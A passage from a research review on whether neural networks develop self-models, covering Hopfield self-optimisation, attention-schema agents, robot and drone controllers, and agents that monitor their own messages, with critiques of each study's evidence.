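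In this example the best state is close to the visited ones, so something like averaging can find it. In other cases the best state can be far from all of them. If one visited state solves one part of a problem and another solves a different part, learning can create a resting state that combines the two solutions. People who use Hopfield networks as memories call such unintended patterns spurious and try to prevent them. These patterns are useful here because the problem consists entirely of relations between pairs of units, which are what the Hebbian rule records.

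### Results

The original test used 100 units in 20 modules of five, with strong weights within modules and weak ones between them. Such a network has about a million resting states, but only two are optimal, and these are mirror images of each other. When the links between modules were of intermediate strength, the learning network found an optimum about 100 times sooner than the same network without learning. In that time, the network without learning had about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. Learning must therefore have enlarged the optimum's basin before the network first reached it.

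*Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, by Watson, Mills and Buckley, gives fuller figures for a network of the same size with weights of 0.01 between modules. Averaged over 100 runs, the network first reached an optimum after 76 relaxations with learning and 1,010 without. Before learning, 0.08 per cent of relaxations ended at an optimum, compared with 95.8 per cent after 150 relaxations with learning. Even 0.08 per cent is about 400 times what we'd expect if all the resting states were equally likely, which fits the claim that better states have larger basins.

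The effect also occurs in larger networks and other designs. Earlier studies had used at most 400 units, but Weber, Koch and Froese (2022), in *Scaling up the self-optimization model*, found similar behaviour with 10,000. Zarco and Froese (2018), in *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, found the effect in networks whose activations change smoothly over time and whose connections between two units have different weights in each direction.

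How much learning helps depends on the structure of the problem. In Zarco and Froese's modular networks with symmetric weights, the share of satisfied constraints rose from 61.8 to 71.7 per cent, but in networks with random symmetric weights it rose only from 54.2 to 55.2 per cent. Random problems have less regularity, so one mediocre solution gives less information about another. Very weak links between modules also make learning harder, because the network needs a huge number of restarts to learn whether each link is positive or negative.

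### Where it breaks

The learning rate has to be right. Weber and colleagues tested 72 rates on a modular network of 100 units, with 2,000 random seeds and 1,000 restarts for learning. They describe four outcomes, in roughly this order as the rate rises:

- The network learns too little and continues to visit many different resting states.
- It converges on a state better than those it reached before learning.
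- It converges on a state that is better than average but within the old range.
- It converges on a state worse than those it reached before, because the weights no longer reflect the original problem.

At the best learning rate, the network had a 65.4 per cent chance of ending at a lower energy than 99.9 per cent of the states reached without learning. The boundaries between the outcomes shift from one random seed to another, so no single rate is safe for every seed. *Biologically-inspired adaptive learning in the Hopfield-network based self-optimization model* proposes adjusting the rate in ways modelled on biological adaptation, which might help.

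More restarts can make up for a low learning rate. One network that hadn't converged after 1,000 restarts found a better state when Weber and colleagues ran it for 17,000. If the rate is too high, extra restarts can't compensate, because the network loses information about the problem it is supposed to solve.

Weber, Koch and colleagues (2023) show this loss on a map-colouring problem in *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks*. Their network had to colour a map of South America with two colours, although the map needs four, so some neighbours had to match. In one version, where longer borders counted for more, the network gave Costa Rica and Panama the same colour, even though changing Costa Rica's colour would have satisfied one more constraint without breaking any others. Learning had altered the weights so much that they no longer contained the constraint that these two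 countries should differ.

This solution was a stable resting state of the altered network, and flipping Costa Rica's colour would have raised the energy under the new weights. The mistake could be detected only by checking the solution against the saved original weights. A learning rate less than a third as high avoided the mistake.

A lower rate doesn't help if the initial weights misrepresent the problem. When Weber and colleagues gave all the constraints equal weight, the network's best solution left three countries without a proper colour, and a standard solver produced the same result. Standard solvers are also much faster, so the method is interesting mainly because the network needs no reward and no examples of good solutions.

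### Self-modelling or self-optimisation?

In *Optimisation in ‘Self-modelling’ Complex Adaptive Systems* (2011), Watson, Buckley and Mills call a system self-modelling if it adds a memory of its own attractors to its behaviour. Zarco and Froese prefer "self-optimization" because the technique "does not involve any explicit internal model." The network doesn't use a separate part of itself as a model, the way a robot might use a simulation of its body. Weber and colleagues also use the newer name, to avoid unresolved debates about whether internal models exist and what they represent.

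The lack of a separate part isn't a strong objection. The 2009 paper points out that one can split the weights into the original ones and the learned changes:

W = W₀ + W_L

If we ignore the cap on weights, each entry of W_L is the number of times two units have agreed at rest minus the number of times they have disagreed, all multiplied by the learning rate. Storing W_L separately and adding its effect to that of W₀ doesn't change how the network works. Stored this way, W_L looks much more like a model, because it summarises where the network tends to end up and steers the network there sooner.

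W_L becomes a less accurate model of the original network as it becomes more useful, which is a better reason for doubt. Early on, it summarises a broad sample of the network's resting states. By the end, it favours a single state, which the original network in the modular experiment reached in fewer than one in a thousand relaxations. W_L matches the behaviour of the altered network only because it caused that behaviour. "Self-modelling" is a fair name for the early stage, but "self-optimisation" better describes the whole process.

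The network easily passes two of the three tests for a self-model, those for information and use. Subtracting the original weights from the current ones gives W_L exactly, so no probe is needed to find the information. Setting the learning rate to zero shows that the network uses it, because the average time to find an optimum in the modular experiment rises from 76 relaxations to 1,010.

It is harder to say whether the information is about the network itself. Each resting state of the map-colouring network is also a possible colouring of the map, so a record of the states it settles into is also a record of promising colourings. Watson and colleagues note that the original energy could come from an outside problem instead of from the network's weights. To test this, one could encode the same problem in two networks that settle in different ways, let each build up its own W_L, and then swap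 the two W_Ls. If both networks did just as well after the swap, the useful information would be about the problem and not about the network.

The memory is also only partly emergent. The network has no training target, but its designers add a rule that stores whatever state it reaches. As in Premakumar and colleagues' experiment, the benefit emerged without anyone building it in.

In some systems, the Hebbian rule may arise without anyone building it in. *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* treats each unit as an agent with a payoff of Σ w_ij s_i s_j, summed over the other agents j. If an agent can adjust its connections while the states stay fixed, it can raise its payoff only by moving each w_ij in the direction of s_i s_j, which is the Hebbian rule. The agents therefore form a collective memory as each raises its own immediate payoff. In 2024, *Natural Induction* extended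 the idea to physical networks that are disturbed from time to time and whose connections give way slightly under stress. Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025), in *Evolution by natural induction*, present this as a way for adaptation to arise without natural selection. A memory that formed this way in a real material or ecosystem would be fully emergent, though it would still be unclear how much of it was about the system itself.

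## Agents that have to keep track of their own attention

Watson and colleagues' Hopfield networks stored their resting states because the designers had added a rule for doing so. A self-model could also arise without such a rule, if an agent earns more reward by tracking itself. The clearest reported case is an agent that had to track where its own attention was.

The experiment tests part of attention schema theory, an account of human awareness that the neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues have developed since 2011. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) describe attention as the process by which signals compete for the brain's limited computing resources. They propose that having a simplified model of this competition, the attention schema, helps the brain control it. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) explains that, in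 the theory, the schema also supplies the information behind claims such as "I am aware of X". Because the schema leaves out the brain's physical machinery, people describe their awareness as something vague, private and non-physical. The experiments with artificial agents bear mainly on the schema's role in controlling attention.

### A schema that the designers supplied

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano trained an agent to catch a falling ball with a paddle that moves along the bottom row of a grid. The agent sees the grid as 10 × 10 pixels, and the ball is a single black pixel. At every step, each of the other pixels has a 50 per cent chance of turning black too, except inside a movable window of 3 × 3 pixels that stands for the spotlight of attention. Outside the window, the noise makes the ball almost impossible to find. The window starts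 on the ball, and the agent has to steer it while also moving the paddle. The ball falls diagonally and then, at an unpredictable point, straight down, so the agent has to keep following it. At each of the ten steps, the agent gains half a point if the ball is in the window and loses half a point if it isn't. It gains two points for catching the ball and loses two for missing it.

The schema was a second 10 × 10 grid, blank except for a black 3 × 3 square at the window's current position. It showed where the agent's attention was but contained no information about the ball.

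After 150,000 training games, agents with this display scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking the ball and 0.8 out of 2 for catching it. Both scores were much lower when Wilterson and Graziano blanked the display during test games. Agents trained without the display scored only about 0.4 for tracking.

In principle, the agents without a display had all the information they needed, because the window appears in the main grid as a clean patch amid the noise. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network, or one trained for longer, might have learned the task without the schema. Their network had only three layers of 200 units, and a ready-made schema made the task much easier for it to learn. The experiment couldn't show whether an agent would develop a schema of its own.

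### A square with no assigned purpose

Piefke and colleagues kept the second grid and its black square but disconnected the square from the window. The agent now moved the square itself, choosing down, down-left or down-right at each step. The agent earned points only for keeping the ball in the window and catching it, so the square's position could matter only if the agent used it for those tasks. The team also removed the earlier agents' memory of previous frames, used larger layers of 1,000 units and switched to a newer learning method.

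They then tested the trained agent on 2,000 new games, and compared it with versions in which they had interfered with the square:

| | Tracking reward (maximum 4) | Catching reward (maximum 2) | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square intact | 3.74 | 1.73 | 93% |
| Square moved at random | 0.93 | −0.03 | 49% |
| Square removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 | 28% |
| Agent trained without a square | −0.39 | −0.84 | 29% |
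| Square wired to follow the window | 3.73 | 1.77 | 94% |

The last column follows from the catching reward, since each game adds or subtracts two points. Even in the fairer test, where the square remained but moved at random, the agent caught only about half as many balls. The agent trained without a square also did badly, although its training hadn't converged and more training might have helped.

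To find out what information the square carried, the team trained a probe with the same structure as the agent's own action network. Using only the second grid, the probe predicted the position of the window's centre, out of 64 possibilities, with 61 per cent accuracy. Guessing would give 1.6 per cent, but a square that moves at random is a better baseline, because the square starts in the same place as the window and both drop one row at each step. With random moves, the probe was still right 40 per cent of the time, so the agent's choice of moves accounts for 21 percentage points of its accuracy. The results were almost the same when the probe predicted only the column, with 60 per cent for the learned moves, 40 for random ones and 12.5 for guessing.

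A probe given only the main grid found the window 60 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for a probe given both grids, so the square added information that the probe couldn't extract from the noisy picture. The square was often in a different column from the window, so it wasn't a copy of it. The agent with an exact copy wired in did no better, presumably because an agent needs only a rough hint to pick out the real window from several clean-looking patches.

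### When keeping track of attention pays

Piefke and colleagues also trained agents at other noise levels, where p is the probability that a pixel outside the window turns black. Randomising the square's moves did the most damage at p = 0.5 and less at lower and higher values. At p = 0, the ball is visible wherever it is. At p = 1, everything outside the window is black, so the window is obvious.

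A rough calculation shows why the levels in between are harder. Any 3 × 3 patch of noise could pass for the window if at most one of its nine pixels is black, since that one could be the ball. The probability of this is

(1 − p)⁹ + 9p(1 − p)⁸

which is 30 per cent at p = 0.25, 2 per cent at p = 0.5 and about one in ten thousand at p = 0.75. The grid has around 40 or more patches that don't overlap the window. A typical frame therefore contains a dozen or more false windows at p = 0.25, about one at 0.5 and practically none at 0.75. This fits two of the team's findings. The probe lost the most from not seeing the square at p = 0.25, and that agent also took the longest to train, at 11,486 epochs compared with 5,797 at p = 0.5 and 222 at p = 1.

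The proposed mechanism is that a self-model helps when the agent's own state affects its performance and the agent can't read that state from its input. The agent also has to control the paddle, but the input always shows the paddle's position, so a separate record of it would add nothing.

The agent's lack of memory probably also matters. An agent that remembered its own moves could add them up to work out the window's position. This agent saw only the current frame, but the square stayed where the agent had put it, so the square could serve as an external memory. Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem gives a reason to expect a model in a similar situation, where a regulator has to store information now because it will need it later. Piefke and colleagues say that a larger network or one with a memory might be better at inferring the window's position without the square. If so,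 we should expect such a network either to use the square less or to hold the schema in its own activations.

### How much the set-up contributed

The square was a strong hint because it shared the window's shape, starting place and three moves. An agent that always made the same move with both would have had a perfect schema, so training only had to make two of the network's outputs more alike. The agent did not settle on exact copying, which suggests that it found a use for the square and didn't just duplicate an output. The experiment leaves open whether a schema would emerge in a resource that looked nothing like the window, which Piefke and colleagues name as the next thing to try.

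Some of the information in the square may be a by-product. The same network moves both the window and the square, so their moves could be correlated even if the agent gained nothing from it. At p = 1, the probe located the window more accurately from the square's learned moves than from random ones, although randomising the moves hardly affected the agent's performance. Piefke and colleagues conclude that a schema develops even where it is barely needed, but the probe could equally have picked up unused information, like the letter c in Ravichander and colleagues' networks. This explanation fails at p = 0.5, where the agent plainly depended on the square.

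The evidence on noise is weaker than the evidence at p = 0.5, because the team trained only one agent at each noise level. Their confidence intervals cover variation between test games but not between training runs, and two agents trained at the same level might differ considerably. The square was most useful at p = 0.5, but the window was hardest to find without the square at p = 0.25. With one agent per level, we can't tell whether this mismatch needs explaining, and the two curves were compared only by eye.

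It is unclear whether the square tracked the agent's attention at all. A tracking reward of 3.74 means that the ball was inside the window about 97 per cent of the time, so anything that carries information about the ball's position also carries information about the window's. The square might have recorded where the ball was last seen, which would make it a model of the outside world. Either record would help the agent catch the ball by leading it to the right part of the grid, but only a record of the window would be a self-model. Randomising the square doesn't separate the two possibilities, because it would destroy either kind of record.

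One could check this with the existing agent. The ball can be in any of the window's three columns, so one could test whether a probe that is given the ball's position finds the window more accurately when it is also given the square's position. One could also push the window off the ball mid-game and see whether the square then follows the window or the ball.

### Do agents with a schema cooperate better?

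Attention schema theory also implies that a schema should help people predict and work with others, if they use the same machinery to model their own attention and other people's. Researchers have tested this with agents whose training included predicting their own attention, so the agents did not develop a schema on their own.

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, trained groups of agents that each saw only part of their surroundings. The agents used transformer-style attention, which scores each patch of the view and passes on more information from patches with high scores. In the schema agents, a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, learned to predict the result of this process. It also controlled attention by producing a mask of ones and zeros that switched off some of the scores. For comparison, the team built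 agents with no recurrent network and agents whose recurrent network worked before, after or in parallel with attention.

In one game, the agents had to keep ghosts out of their view, and in the other, two agents cleaned a maze together. Over ten random seeds, the schema agents earned the highest rewards in the ghost game, and a schema design also did best in the maze. A version that predicted its attention but had no mask did less well, so prediction alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit. Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage "marginal". All the games involved several agents, but the schema may have helped each agent control its own attention without helping it understand the others. The team did not test whether the schema could predict another agent's attention, and left that for future work.

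Farrell and colleagues tested that more directly, using networks adapted from Liu's design. They first trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. For the schema networks, predicting their own attention made up 5 per cent of the training target. One network, the sender, then classified pictures while the researchers recorded its attention scores. They shuffled the scores in half of the records. Another network, the receiver, had to learn which records were real and which were shuffled. The researchers froze all of the receiver except its final block, so it had to rely mostly on what it had learned earlier. Its accuracy, averaged over 27 measurements for each combination, was:

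| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Giving the sender a schema raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, and giving the receiver one raised it by about 6. The receiver's schema made a clear difference only if the sender had one too. With a sender without one, it added less than two points, which is within the margin of error. So schemas mainly made networks easier to read, and there is weaker evidence that they made networks better at reading others.

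Farrell and colleagues suggest that the networks became easier to read because learning to predict their own attention made it more regular, consistent with the simplification Premakumar and colleagues reported. But the schema networks, unlike the ordinary ones, also had Liu's mask, and the researchers recorded their attention after the mask had set some scores to zero. If the zeros formed a regular pattern, shuffling would break it up and make the fakes easy to spot, whether or not the network had learned to predict anything. Training senders with the mask but without the prediction target would show how much of the effect is due to each.

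The task also doesn't require understanding what another agent is attending to. A receiver can tell that a record has been shuffled without knowing which part of the picture the sender was using, much as a person can recognise scrambled text in a language they don't speak.

A schema did not make the networks more accurate on the pictures themselves, or help when the researchers retrained them on a different pair of picture types. Farrell and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit is specific to attention and doesn't come from the schema networks' extra parts, though the experiment could easily have missed a small general benefit. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) does report gains on ordinary tasks with a different design, including image classifiers that were more accurate and learned faster. Its module compresses a transformer's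 attention scores into a limited set of learned codes, reconstructs the scores from these codes and adds the reconstruction to the original scores. Since the module's loss rewards accurate reconstruction, it may also push the transformer towards simpler patterns of attention, so these gains could be another effect of regularisation.

In their last experiment, Farrell and colleagues had pairs of networks colour in a picture together. On each turn, both networks chose pixels without knowing the other's choice, and they shared the reward

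R = 0.5d / (1 + 1.7v)

where d is the number of newly coloured pixels and v the number that both networks chose on that turn. A single overlapping pixel is enough to divide the reward by 2.7, so it pays to predict where the partner will go. Over 15 repetitions, the average reward was 2.04 for pairs in which both networks had a schema, 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without one. The average overlap was 54.5, 54.9 and 57.8 pixels respectively. Two schema networks thus earned about 16 per cent more than two ordinary ones, with about 6 per cent less overlap.

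In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema unexpectedly learned to colour few pixels, while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema network had become predictable, which let its partner colour more freely. However, a network that colours very little is easy to avoid even if its choices are unpredictable, and the pair may just have found a workable way to divide the task. It would help to know how well each kind of network colours a picture alone, since a schema network that is better at colouring would also raise its team's reward.

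Later papers often describe these results as stronger than they are. Premakumar and colleagues write that adding a schema "greatly improves performance" when agents have to cooperate, but Liu and colleagues claimed only a marginal advantage. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (2026), Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues cite four studies, by Wilterson and Graziano, Liu, Piefke, and Farrell, as consistent evidence that a schema improves performance on cooperative tasks. In two of the four, including the only one in which the schema was emergent, a single agent was trained to catch a ball.

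## Robots and small agents that separate themselves from their tasks and surroundings

The ball-catching agent had to track something that changed at every step. A robot's body hardly changes, but everything the robot does depends on it, so engineers have often given robots a model of their own bodies. It is harder to tell whether a controller develops such a model by itself, partly because a controller can be perfectly adapted to a body without containing a separate description of it.

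### Robots given a self-model

In 2006, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson programmed a four-legged robot to work out a physical model of its own body, which it used to produce a walking gait. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues point out in *On the origins of self-modeling* (2022) that the method relied on a simulator that already contained the laws of mechanics. Later robots learned more from data. In 2019, Kwiatkowski and Lipson had a robot arm move along about a thousand random trajectories, and a neural network learned from them to simulate the arm, according to Columbia Engineering. In 2022, a robot built by Chen and colleagues watched itself move for about three hours and learned what space its body fills for given motor commands, Columbia Engineering reports. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), a humanoid first learned which parts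 of an image were its own body, with over 99.5 per cent accuracy, and then used its own labels to train a three-dimensional self-model. None of these self-models is emergent, because the designers set out to produce them.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how much such a model helps in six simulated robots that differed in their degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways a body can move. Each robot moved at random, and a network learned to predict the robot's next state from its current state and motor command. A second network then learned to walk by practising entirely inside this self-model. For comparison, an identical network got the same amount of data from the simulator but had no self-model. With 1,000 samples, the benefit of the self-model rose with the degrees of freedom, which accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in benefit between robots (R² = 0.90).

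The trend comes from only six robots, and the measure exaggerates it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues expressed the benefit as a percentage of what the comparison learner achieved. With so little data, that learner may achieve almost nothing on a complicated body, so any success becomes a very large percentage. On a real robot with 12 degrees of freedom, the self-model improved performance by 3,000 per cent, but over a learner that never walked forward.

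After using its self-model for walking, one robot used the same model to learn to jump, without collecting any new data. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a simple animal with few tasks can manage with a single model that combines its body and its tasks, but that a complex animal with many tasks benefits from keeping them separate. If so, a network that has to learn several behaviours with the same body might model the body separately from the tasks without being trained to.

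### One controller, three behaviours

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues looked for this separation in a simulated robot with four legs and eight motorised joints. An ordinary network with two hidden layers of 150 units controlled the robot, turning 48 measurements into eight motor commands. They first rewarded the robot for walking forward. Once its performance levelled off, they rewarded it for wiggling (turning on the spot) and then for bobbing (hopping up and down), each time continuing from the existing weights. They repeated this cycle 50 times. Only the reward changed, while the body, the flat ground and the friction stayed the same.

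The team then analysed the controller as it stood at the end of each phase:

1. They ran all the versions on the same sample of observations, drawn from all three behaviours, and recorded the activations.
2. Within each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of units, which is close to 1 if the two units' activations rise and fall together and close to −1 if they move in opposite directions. They linked two units if the size of this number, ignoring its sign, was at least 0.70. Units connected by a chain of links formed a group.
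3. They matched each unit before a change of behaviour with one unit after it, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
4. They gave each matched pair a persistence score p, the average of two similarities. One compares the two units' activations, and the other compares how the two units relate to the rest of their layer.

The team called the largest group in each layer the "self" and pooled all the other units as "task" units. A unit's change is 100(1 − p), so the gap between the two sets is

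Δ = (average change of task units) − (average change of self units)

The gap was consistent, averaging 16.9 percentage points over 916 changes of behaviour in ten training runs. The team gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹⁵⁶ but warns against taking it literally, because successive changes within a run aren't independent. The self group grew early in training and then levelled off at about 80 units in the first layer and 30 in the second.

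As a control, the team trained robots only to walk, for the same total number of phases. The largest groups in these controllers stayed small. They were barely more persistent than the other units in the first layer and only modestly more persistent in the second. Robots that only wiggled or only bobbed gave similar results, so long training alone doesn't produce the effect. The team had expected a robot with one task to form a single large group that did everything, but it formed many small ones.

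In a six-legged robot with 18 joints, the self group was again more persistent in both layers, over six runs. A robot arm trained on sets of three to five tasks, such as hammering, closing a tap and pulling out a peg, showed the same separation in all four sets. The similarity threshold was 0.70 for the first robot, 0.55 for the six-legged robot and 0.90 for the arm. The gap on the first robot held across a wide range of thresholds, so the choice of threshold probably doesn't explain the result, but using different thresholds makes group sizes hard to compare across robots.

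To test whether the self group mattered for learning, the team interfered with it just as the first robot began a new behaviour. In one test, they froze the weights coming into some of the units. Robots learned slightly better with self units frozen than with the same number of task units frozen, by a median of 1.6 per cent over 594 matched pairs of runs. In the other test, they replaced the weights of up to 40 units per layer with random ones of a similar size. Robots did slightly worse when these were self units, by a median of 0.6 per cent over 504 pairs. When the team resampled the data, the results were in the predicted direction in 93 per cent of samples for freezing and 91 per cent for random weights, though a rank-based comparison gave stronger support.

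The freezing result adds little evidence, because freezing units that would barely have changed anyway is bound to do less harm than freezing units that need to change. The damage test is more informative. It suggests the self group does something useful for more than one behaviour, but the effect is small.

### From stable to self

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues interpret the stable group as a representation of the robot's body. But they defined the self as the largest group before looking at what it represented, and their definition doesn't mention a body.

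The scoring may also favour large groups. Suppose that 80 units have nearly the same activations because they all carry one signal. If that signal survives training, each of them will have a close match afterwards, no matter how training rearranges them. A unit with no near-duplicates gets a high score only if its own signal survives. The second half of the score has the same bias, since members of a tight group relate to the rest of the layer in much the same way. The persistence of 80 units might therefore mean only that the network kept a single signal. This could also explain the control, where the largest groups were small and so had less advantage.

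A simple check would be to compare each unit with its own earlier version instead of matching units across controllers. Researchers normally need matching because units in separately trained networks don't correspond to one another, but here each phase started from the weights of the last one, so the seventeenth unit of the walking controller becomes the seventeenth unit of the wiggling controller. It would also help to compare the self group with a smaller group that is equally tight.

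Even if the persistence is real, a body isn't needed to explain it. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on five kinds of object and then on five others. The layers near the input hardly changed during the second task, and freezing the lowest ones had little effect on how well the network learned it. Most of the forgetting came from the layers near the output. These classifiers had no body to represent, and their early layers presumably stayed the same because both tasks could use the same features, such as edges and textures.

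A robot that walks, wiggles and bobs can likewise reuse features such as how far it is tilting or how fast it is rising. This predicts what Jhunjhunwala and colleagues found, including a larger stable group in the first layer and little harm from freezing it. The shared features can end up in different layers. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) describes networks in which the early layers cause the forgetting and the deeper ones stay the same, and in the hexapod the gap was larger in the second layer.

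The arm further weakens the bodily interpretation. Its controller outputs only four numbers, which move the hand and work the gripper, while the simulator controls the joints. The controller can do its tasks with very little information about the arm's body, yet the same kind of stable group appears.

No published test shows that the group encodes the body. The team didn't train a probe to read any property of the body from the group, and they could hardly have done so with this design, because a probe needs a quantity that varies between recordings and the robot's leg lengths and masses never changed. Gravity and friction were also constant, so the experiment can't separate the robot from its surroundings. The controller's weights fit the body, but they may do so without representing it.

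### Controllers that have to work out which body they have

The missing test is possible when one network has to control many different bodies. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) simulated 1,000 different quadrotors (drones with four propellers) and trained a separate controller for each. They then trained one small network to imitate all 1,000 controllers without any input identifying the drone it was flying. This network has only 2,084 weights, plus a memory of 16 numbers that carries over from one moment to the next.

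The right motor command depends on the drone. A drone with strong motors for its weight needs less power to hover than one with weak motors, and a single observation isn't enough to determine which kind the network is controlling. The network can infer this only by comparing its past commands with how the drone then moved.

Eschmann and colleagues recorded 100 new flights for each drone and trained a linear probe to read the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the network's memory. On held-out recordings, the probe explained about 95 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.949), and its estimates improved as a flight went on. Some drones may have appeared in both the probe's training and test data, but a linear probe on 16 numbers is too simple to memorise 1,000 drones.

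This is better evidence of an emergent self-model than the stable group is. No training target included the ratio, and since gravity was the same for every drone, the differences the probe detected were differences between bodies. The network very likely uses this information, because it flew ten real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms and quickly adjusted to the extra weight when the team rested a tool on top of one in flight. A direct test would be to shift the memory along the direction the probe reads and see whether the motor commands change as they would for a heavier drone.

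Legged robots can adapt in a similar way. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one controller on many randomly generated robots, and it then coped with damaged limbs and failed motors on robots it had never controlled. But an inferred body model isn't always as good as one supplied by the designers. In *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a controller that could infer its body only from its past movements learned to stay upright and walk, but its reward levelled off noticeably below that of a controller given the body's measurements.

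### Agents that check their own messages

A network can also keep track of what it has just done. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of agents that had to communicate. Each agent has a private state, 0, 1 or 2, which it sees only at the first of ten steps. At every step it chooses one action that depends on its own state and one that depends on its partner's. The correct action for the partner's state is

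(partner's state + own context + step number) mod 3

where the context is another number that the agent can see and "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. An agent can also send one of six tokens, which have no meaning to begin with, or stay silent. Both agents earn more when their actions are right, but speaking has a small cost.

Wu and Xiao then added an echo, an input that shows the agent its own previous message, but replaced the message with a random token a quarter of the time. In all ten runs, the agents developed a mismatch detector: they became more likely to speak after a corrupted echo than after a clean one. The difference averaged 12 percentage points but varied widely, and was only about one point in the weakest run.

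An agent could react to an unusual input without registering that the message is its own. To check this, Wu and Xiao trained further agents with other kinds of feedback. They then altered one token in the feedback and measured how much more likely the agent became to speak at the next step:

| Feedback during training | Runs | Rise after altering the agent's own token (percentage points) | Rise after altering the partner's token (percentage points) |
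|---|---|---|---|
| Own last message | 10 | 23.1 | −0.1 |
| None | 10 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Own message from a different episode | 10 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Both agents' messages, in random order | 5 | 23.5 | 7.0 |

Agents learned to ignore feedback from a different episode, which looks the same statistically but has nothing to do with the current message. When both messages arrived unlabelled and in random order, agents still reacted much more to a change in their own, so they must have learned which message was theirs.

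Some of the evidence for how the detector works is weaker. A linear probe could read an agent's chosen message from its activations with 100 per cent accuracy, which Wu and Xiao take as a sign that the agent holds a reference to compare the echo with. But the probe was bound to succeed, because the network computes the message from those same activations in a single linear step. There is better evidence in the fact that agents reacted equally strongly whether the researchers changed the message itself or only its echo. In both cases the feedback differed from what the agent had chosen, so the agent seems to compare the feedback with that choice.

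"Repair" is also an imprecise description of what the agents sent in response. When agents spoke again after a corrupted echo, the new token matched the echoed one in 39 per cent of cases. In a later variant, where an agent's state could change partway through, agents almost never copied the echo and nearly always sent the token that fitted their new state. This later result is based on four runs.

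The agents didn't need the detector to do the task. On a clean channel, communication raised the average accuracy of their actions by 28.8 percentage points with the echo and 28.3 without it. The detector did help on the noisy channel used in training, where communication raised accuracy about the partner's state by 54.2 points with the echo and 52.4 without it. When Wu and Xiao replaced the message sent after a mismatch with an unrelated token, the partner's accuracy fell in all ten runs.

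A mismatch made the agent more likely to speak when a corrected message would help its partner more. At step 1, a corrected message raised the partner's accuracy by 25 points, and a mismatch made the agent 36 points more likely to speak. These effects fell to 8 and 16 points at step 2, and to 1 and 3 points at step 3, when the partner usually knew the state already. This suggests that the reward encouraged the agents to develop the detector, even though they could have managed without it.

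As with the movable square in the attention experiment, the designers supplied a resource but did not specify how to use it. The resulting self-model covers little more than the agent's latest message, but Wu and Xiao tested what it represented more thoroughly than most studies in this field.

### A network that didn't separate itself from the world

Ye asked whether a network would come to represent its own influence separately from everything else. The network predicts a four-channel signal, and its own action is added to the first channel. Ye reports mostly failures and describes twelve ideas that didn't work.

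The first was that a large enough layer would divide into a part for the self and a part for the world. Instead, the two overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Ye's explanation is that nothing in training favoured a separation. Designers can impose one, as Pivovarov and Shumsky did in *MARTI-5* (2025). Their game-playing agent, which isn't a neural network, counts an object on the screen as part of itself if knowing the agent's last action makes the object's next position at least twice as predictable.

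Ye's main result concerns memory. The network could allow for its own actions when predicting the signal, but once it stopped acting, a probe could hardly tell that it had acted recently. The probe identified only 12.3 per cent of the moments within 50 steps of an action, even after Ye had added a training target that asked for exactly this information. Making the actions stronger raised the figure by 1.9 points. Ye then gave the network an extra input, a running trace of its own actions:

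τ(t) = 0.95 τ(t − 1) + 0.05 |a(t)|

where a(t) is the action at step t. The probe now identified 56.5 per cent of these moments. Ye concludes that a network needs a dedicated channel, similar to the body's sense of its own movements, before it can represent itself explicitly.

After the last action, the trace shrinks by 5 per cent per step, so about 8 per cent of it (0.95⁵⁰) remains after 50 steps. The input alone therefore shows fairly well whether the network has acted within the last 50 steps, so by Li and colleagues' standard, the network hasn't learned this representation.

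Two features of the set-up may explain why the network failed without the trace. Actions affected the signal immediately, so once the network had stopped acting, information about its past actions no longer helped it predict anything. The training method also doesn't seem to pass gradients back through earlier steps, which would make it hard for the network to learn to store something for later. The same type of recurrent network did much better in Wu and Xiao's study, where the reward depended on remembering the agent's own state. The agent saw that state only at the first step, but a probe could read it perfectly at all ten.

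Ye also argues that self-representations last only as long as they are useful. In Ye's experiment, an extra training target made two networks encode whether they were currently acting. The first network's actions came from its own state, while the second's were matched noise. Ye then removed the extra target and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. A probe's accuracy stayed at 94.9 per cent for the first network and fell from 91.9 to 53.9 per cent for the second.

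However, Ye froze all the weights for those 5,000 steps, so training can't have discarded a representation because it was useless. The difference must come from the inputs the two networks received or from how their activations drifted. Most of Ye's results also come from a single training run. They show that separation doesn't happen automatically, but they are weak evidence about what would cause it.

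### When a separate self-model is worth having

The clearest positive cases involve facts that vary and affect the reward but that the current input doesn't reveal. The drone controller needs information about its thrust-to-weight ratio, and the communicating agent benefits from remembering its last message. The window's position in the attention experiment is the same kind of fact.

The network also needs a way to get the information and store it. The drone controller can infer what its body is like from its commands and the resulting motion, and it has a memory to accumulate the evidence. The communicating agent can discover that a message was garbled only through the echo. No detector formed when the echo was missing or came from another episode. Ye's network could have remembered its own actions, but doing so would not have helped it.

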